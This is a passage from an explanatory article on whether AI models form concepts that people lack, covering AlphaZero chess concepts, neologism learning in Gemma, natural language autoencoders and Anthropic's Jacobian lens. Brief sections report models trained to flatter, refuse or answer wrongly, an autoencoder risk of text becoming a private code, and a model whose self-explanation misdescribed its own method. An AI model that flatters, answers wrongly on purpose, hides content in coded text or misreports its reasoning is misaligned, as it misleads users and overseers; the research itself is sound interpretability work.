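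*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models, most of them trained on molecules, materials or proteins. Some received molecules as strings of symbols and others as the positions of atoms in space. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately had representations more similar to those of the best model, as we would expect if the world itself leads models to certain representations. However, training data influenced the representations more than architecture did. Much of the data also came from simulations, which rely on human theories of physics.

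On structures very different from their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. The overall arrangement of these representations was more similar across models, but their nearest neighbours matched less. As with the untrained language models, similarity alone can be a sign that the representations capture very little about the input, so a comparison also has to check that the models make good predictions.

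In *The Platonic Universe* (2025), the research group UniverseTBD compared eleven families of models on images and spectra of galaxies. The results gave more support to the idea that models agree on which galaxies are most alike than to the idea that their representations fully converge. Most of the models had learned from ordinary images, so their shared training could explain the agreement even though galaxies are not products of human culture.

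### Whether likeness to people rises and then falls

As models become more capable, their concepts might become more like human ones up to a point and then less like them. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah once sketched a similar curve for how easy models are to understand. In his sketch, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need. Models near human level use clear concepts that people recognise, and models far beyond it use unfamiliar ones.

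The comparisons with human judgements give some evidence for the rise, since larger models rated words more like people do. Expert neurons and free associations showed neither a clear gain nor a decline among the larger models. The neuron measure had little room to improve, because it was already close to the level of agreement between people.

A decline in agreement with human categories would be hard to interpret even if researchers found one. Tests based on those categories count every departure as an error, even if it is an improvement. A few centuries ago, a model that grouped whales with cows instead of cod would have seemed less human to most people, but its concept would have predicted more about whales, such as that they breathe air and produce milk. Researchers would have to check whether the model's grouping predicts better than the human one.

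A single curve may also be too simple. If Yudkowsky is right, concepts such as "electron" could stay close to ours while concepts such as "easy to understand" become less like ours, and an average over both would hide the difference. Existing tests mostly cover objects and common words, so they would probably miss changes in concepts of the second kind.

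## Looking for concepts that have no human name

Most of the methods described so far are poorly suited to finding any concepts that language models use and people lack, because they rely on English labels or on relations that researchers choose in advance. Published findings therefore come mostly from the parts of a model that resemble human thought, and can make the whole model seem more human than it is.

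A wrong label can hide an unfamiliar concept better than no label. Suppose a feature is active on prime numbers, and the person labelling it has never heard of primes. The examples include 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, so the obvious label is "odd numbers". This label correctly predicts whether the feature is active for 19 of the numbers from 1 to 24, and the five exceptions (1, 2, 9, 15 and 21) look like noise. A survey would then count the feature as another human concept.

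Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describe the problem using two overlapping sets, H for what people know and M for what a machine knows. They argue that interpretability research has concentrated on the overlap and neglected M − H, what only the machine knows.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues looked for such knowledge in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another, and searched for concepts as follows:

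1. They chose positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. This favours ideas that the program learned late in training.
2. They compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered. They looked for a vector v for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations along the chosen and rejected continuations. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.) Of the vectors that qualified, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have many zeros.
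3. They picked positions that illustrated each concept and used them to train an earlier version of the network, to see whether it learned to choose AlphaZero's moves in new positions of the same kind. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.
4. They kept a vector only if activations from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than activations from human games. This removed another 27.1 percent of those that remained.

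None of these steps requires a name for the concept. The researchers then tested whether four grandmasters could learn the concepts from examples. The grandmasters attempted some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44. Each had only 12 or 16 puzzles per stage. Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the continuations and 24 of 52 afterward.

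The increase is encouraging, but no comparison group practised on other puzzles, and the second set may have been easier. The evidence from the earlier version of the network is better controlled. That version learned a concept faster from positions that illustrated it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for a concept at first and two afterwards. In one of these puzzles, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn's new position makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. In another, its plan is to advance a pawn from in front of its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". A different concept, playing for space despite having fewer pieces or pawns, did not seem to be understood. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to the king's safety.

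The researchers could describe both concepts in ordinary chess terms, so the new part may be how AlphaZero combines and prioritises the ideas. This is still the clearest case of experts learning something apparently new to them from a machine's internal representations. But the filters favour concepts that a student can learn from a few examples, so the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

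### A new word for a concept

With language models, researchers can also try to name a concept. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new token to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. The only weights they trained were the token's row of the embedding matrix. Each question in the training examples ended with a request such as "Give me a ~c answer", where ~c is the new token, and the answers all shared some property, such as being one sentence long.

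They then asked Gemma what the word meant. To check the reply, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and calculated

score = (result − normal result) / (result in training examples − normal result)

In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for one-sentence answers. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. When the researchers requested "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8, which is 65 percent of the way to the training examples' average. The word also worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Hewitt's essay *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* adds that "lack" reproduced the terse tone of the training examples better than an explicit request for a single sentence.

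The main experiment covered seven properties:

| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

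The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, but they weren't entirely Gemma's. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised the replies. Gemini's summary could therefore include a property that Gemma's replies displayed but didn't describe.

A high score also doesn't make a description accurate. The description for wrong answers scored 127 percent, but its instructions to Gemma were to write random characters, misspell words or refuse to engage. Many other instructions would also produce wrong answers.

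Some of the synonyms seem to reflect the words that training started from. Each new word began as a copy of either "accurate" or "single". The synonyms for the new word for short answers included "exact" and "precise", and those for the new word for frequent use of "like" included "solitary" and "lone". An odd synonym may therefore be left over from the starting word rather than a sign of an unfamiliar concept.

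All seven properties have English names, so the experiment tested whether a new word can stand for a known concept. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a concept without a name when they trained a word for answers that a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference answer. Nobody could easily recognise such answers by reading them. With the new word, 67 percent of Gemma's answers qualified, compared with 28 percent when the prompt contained five examples instead. This shows that a word can make a model follow a distinction that people can't easily see, but not that the model can explain it. Hewitt acknowledges in the essay that it is still unknown when models can describe what they have learned.

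### Turning activations into sentences

Neologism learning starts from examples that a researcher has chosen. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that starts from the activations. A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it converts an activation into English text instead of a list of features. One language model, the verbalizer, writes the text. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the original activation from the text alone. The two train together, and the training rewards a close match between the recovered activation and the original. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the text is uninformative at first and improves as the match gets closer.

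This method needs no fixed list of concepts, and it can use a whole passage to describe something that has no single word. But the reconstructor may interpret the text differently than a human reader would. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a sailor in Lisbon" whenever an activation has some nameless property, and the reconstructor learns to add that property whenever it receives the phrase. The reconstruction then matches the original activation more closely, even though the property has nothing to do with sailors or Lisbon.

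Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) point out this risk in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It arises because the reconstructor can adapt to whatever the verbalizer makes up. One test would be to paraphrase the description. If the meaning matters, "a seaman in Portugal's capital" should lead to nearly the same activation as the original wording, but it probably won't if the original wording has become a code.

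### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, approached the problem from the other side. They looked for the part of an activation that a model is in a position to put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text. Record the residual stream at one layer and position, and the stream near the end of the model at that position and all later ones.
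2. Calculate how much each number in the later vectors would change if each number in the earlier vector changed slightly. A table of such rates is called a Jacobian.
3. Average these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts. This gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
4. To read a residual-stream vector h, multiply it by J, apply the model's usual rescaling, and multiply by the unembedding matrix U:

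scores = norm(h·J)·U

The tokens with the highest scores are the lens's readout. (As in the formula for M, vectors are rows here.)

The averaging separates what a direction generally stands for from its effect in one text. Suppose that strengthening a direction raises the logit of "spider" by 2, 1, 2 and 1 in four texts. It also raises the logit of "8" by 3 in the first text, where the question is how many legs the animal has, but has no effect on "8" in the others. In the first text, "8" rises more than "spider". On average, though, "spider" rises by 1.5 and "8" by only 0.75, so the lens labels the direction "spider".

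For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readouts in roughly the first third of the layers were mostly meaningless.

The lens provides a direction for every token at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a combination of enough lens vectors could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore counted only the part of an activation that a few lens vectors, typically no more than 25, could reproduce with positive weights. They call this part the J-space. It accounted for at most 10 percent of the variance in activations, after a correction for what random directions would explain. In vectors that represented particular concepts, the median share was 6 to 7 percent.

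### What the verbalizable part does

This part has large effects despite its small share. When the researchers replaced the lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) notes that if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, these answers would not all have changed together.

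To compare the verbalizable part with the rest, Gurnee and colleagues obtained concept vectors by averaging activations over prompts, then split each vector in two. In one test, the model thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and named it. In the other, it answered two-step questions like the one about the spider. The table shows how often a swap worked:

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest answers | New answer to a two-step question |
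|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Verbalizable part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the verbalizable part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first column is partly a result of the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. The two-step questions are more informative, since the swapped concept is not the answer. But all of these concepts have names, and the results may not apply to concepts that don't.

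The swaps also worked much better for some kinds of concept than others. In the experiment with France and China, 42 of 48 swaps between countries succeeded, but none of the 48 swaps between number words did. Either the model handles small numbers outside the verbalizable part, or it represents them in directions that don't match the tokens' lens vectors.

The model can use some information without going through this part. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model called a Spanish passage French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the lens showed no numbers when the model only had to break lines at the right width, but numbers appeared when the researchers asked how many characters a line had, even though the model must have been tracking the width in both cases.

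In their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache discuss how many concepts the workspace can hold. About 25 lens vectors are active at once, but many are redundant. Further tests by Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the workspace holds only one or two unrelated ideas per layer, and about six across all layers. When the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". Several words can therefore stand for one concept, so a nameless concept might appear as a group of words with no connection a reader would recognise.

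Dehaene and Naccache also note that the readouts are "spiky", with a few tokens scoring far above the rest. They would expect this from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, as they believe human thought does. That would make these concepts more like words than gradual shades of meaning. However, the lens has one vector for each token, so it is better suited to finding word-like concepts than other kinds.

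### Heads that spread verbalizable concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for attention heads that specialise in carrying verbalizable concepts to later positions. They measured how much each head's W_OV lengthens lens vectors compared with random directions, and whether its output for each lens vector still resembles that vector more than it resembles the others. They called the top 1 percent of heads in the relevant layers broadcast heads.

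Removing these heads disrupted the readouts more than the model's predictions. In the most affected layers, 67 percent of the lens's top 25 tokens remained, compared with 86 percent after removing random heads from the same layers. The most likely next token changed at 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads. In another test, the researchers added a concept's lens vector while the model read a message, then asked it what thought someone had injected. Removing the broadcast heads reduced the rate of correct reports from 54 to 9 percent.

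Broadcast heads resemble concept induction heads, since both copy meanings. The second measure gives high scores only to heads that copy faithfully, so a head that turns "small" into "large" would score badly even though it works with concepts that have names. The search therefore finds heads that copy concepts and misses heads that apply relations to them.

The researchers repeated the search with directions that have little content that can be put into words, including many sparse autoencoder features, and found no comparably specialised heads. This is weak evidence against widely shared concepts without names, because if only a few of those features stood for such concepts, the averages would hide any heads that copy them.

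### What the remainder could be

At least 90 percent of the variance lies outside the verbalizable part. This variance could be noise, routine information about the text, or concepts without names. The researchers have evidence about the first two.

The remainder holds accurate information about the text, including properties with ordinary names. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. This made "python" much stronger in the readout but hardly affected a probe for Python in the remainder. Real Python code did affect the probe. In a similar test, a sentence in the past tense moved a probe for tense by six standard deviations, while "past" ranked low in the readout.

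Much of what lies outside the verbalizable part seems to be bookkeeping. The sparse autoencoder features that matched the lens vectors least included ones for the variable in a loop that counts down, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. People can describe each of these in a phrase, so a feature outside the verbalizable part can still have a human description. But these descriptions come from automatic labelling, the source of the selection problem, so a label like "first digit of a page range" could be as incomplete as "odd numbers".

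Another part of the remainder may be concepts whose names are too long for the lens. "Photosynthesis" takes up several tokens, so it appeared only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens for about 12,700 whole words, which could show the full word. A third, the oracle lens, produces phrases that together reproduce an activation. In Claude Haiku 4.5, these phrases accounted for 31 percent of the variance, but the activations were rescaled first, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 10 percent. The oracle's reconstructor stays fixed while the model that writes the phrases is trained, so a private code is less likely to develop than in a natural language autoencoder.

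The researchers couldn't interpret some readouts. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without single-token names, or meaningful content that they failed to recognise.

Several observations would help to distinguish noise, bookkeeping and concepts that have no name. If part of an activation is noise, replacing it with the same part from an unrelated text should not change the model's later predictions. If it is bookkeeping, replacing it should mainly affect narrow tasks such as ending a line, and simple facts about the nearby text should predict its value. If it is a nameless concept, it should recur in many kinds of text, and changing it should alter the model's answers to different questions in a consistent way. The best English description of the concept would have exceptions, but they would be the same each time. For example, someone with no word for primes might describe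 them as "odd numbers", and 9, 15 and 21 would always be exceptions.

Researchers could also repeat the grandmaster experiment with a language model's concepts. They would show people examples without a label and ask them to sort new ones. If people sorted them better than they could with the best description, they would have learned a real concept that the description missed. If people failed but another model succeeded, the concept would be real but hard for people to learn, at least from examples.

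Asking the model to name the concept would be simpler but less reliable. Dehaene and Naccache point out that people often give false explanations of their own mental processes. They add that earlier Anthropic research found something similar in a language model, whose explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used. A model's name for one of its own concepts would therefore have to pass the same tests as any other label.
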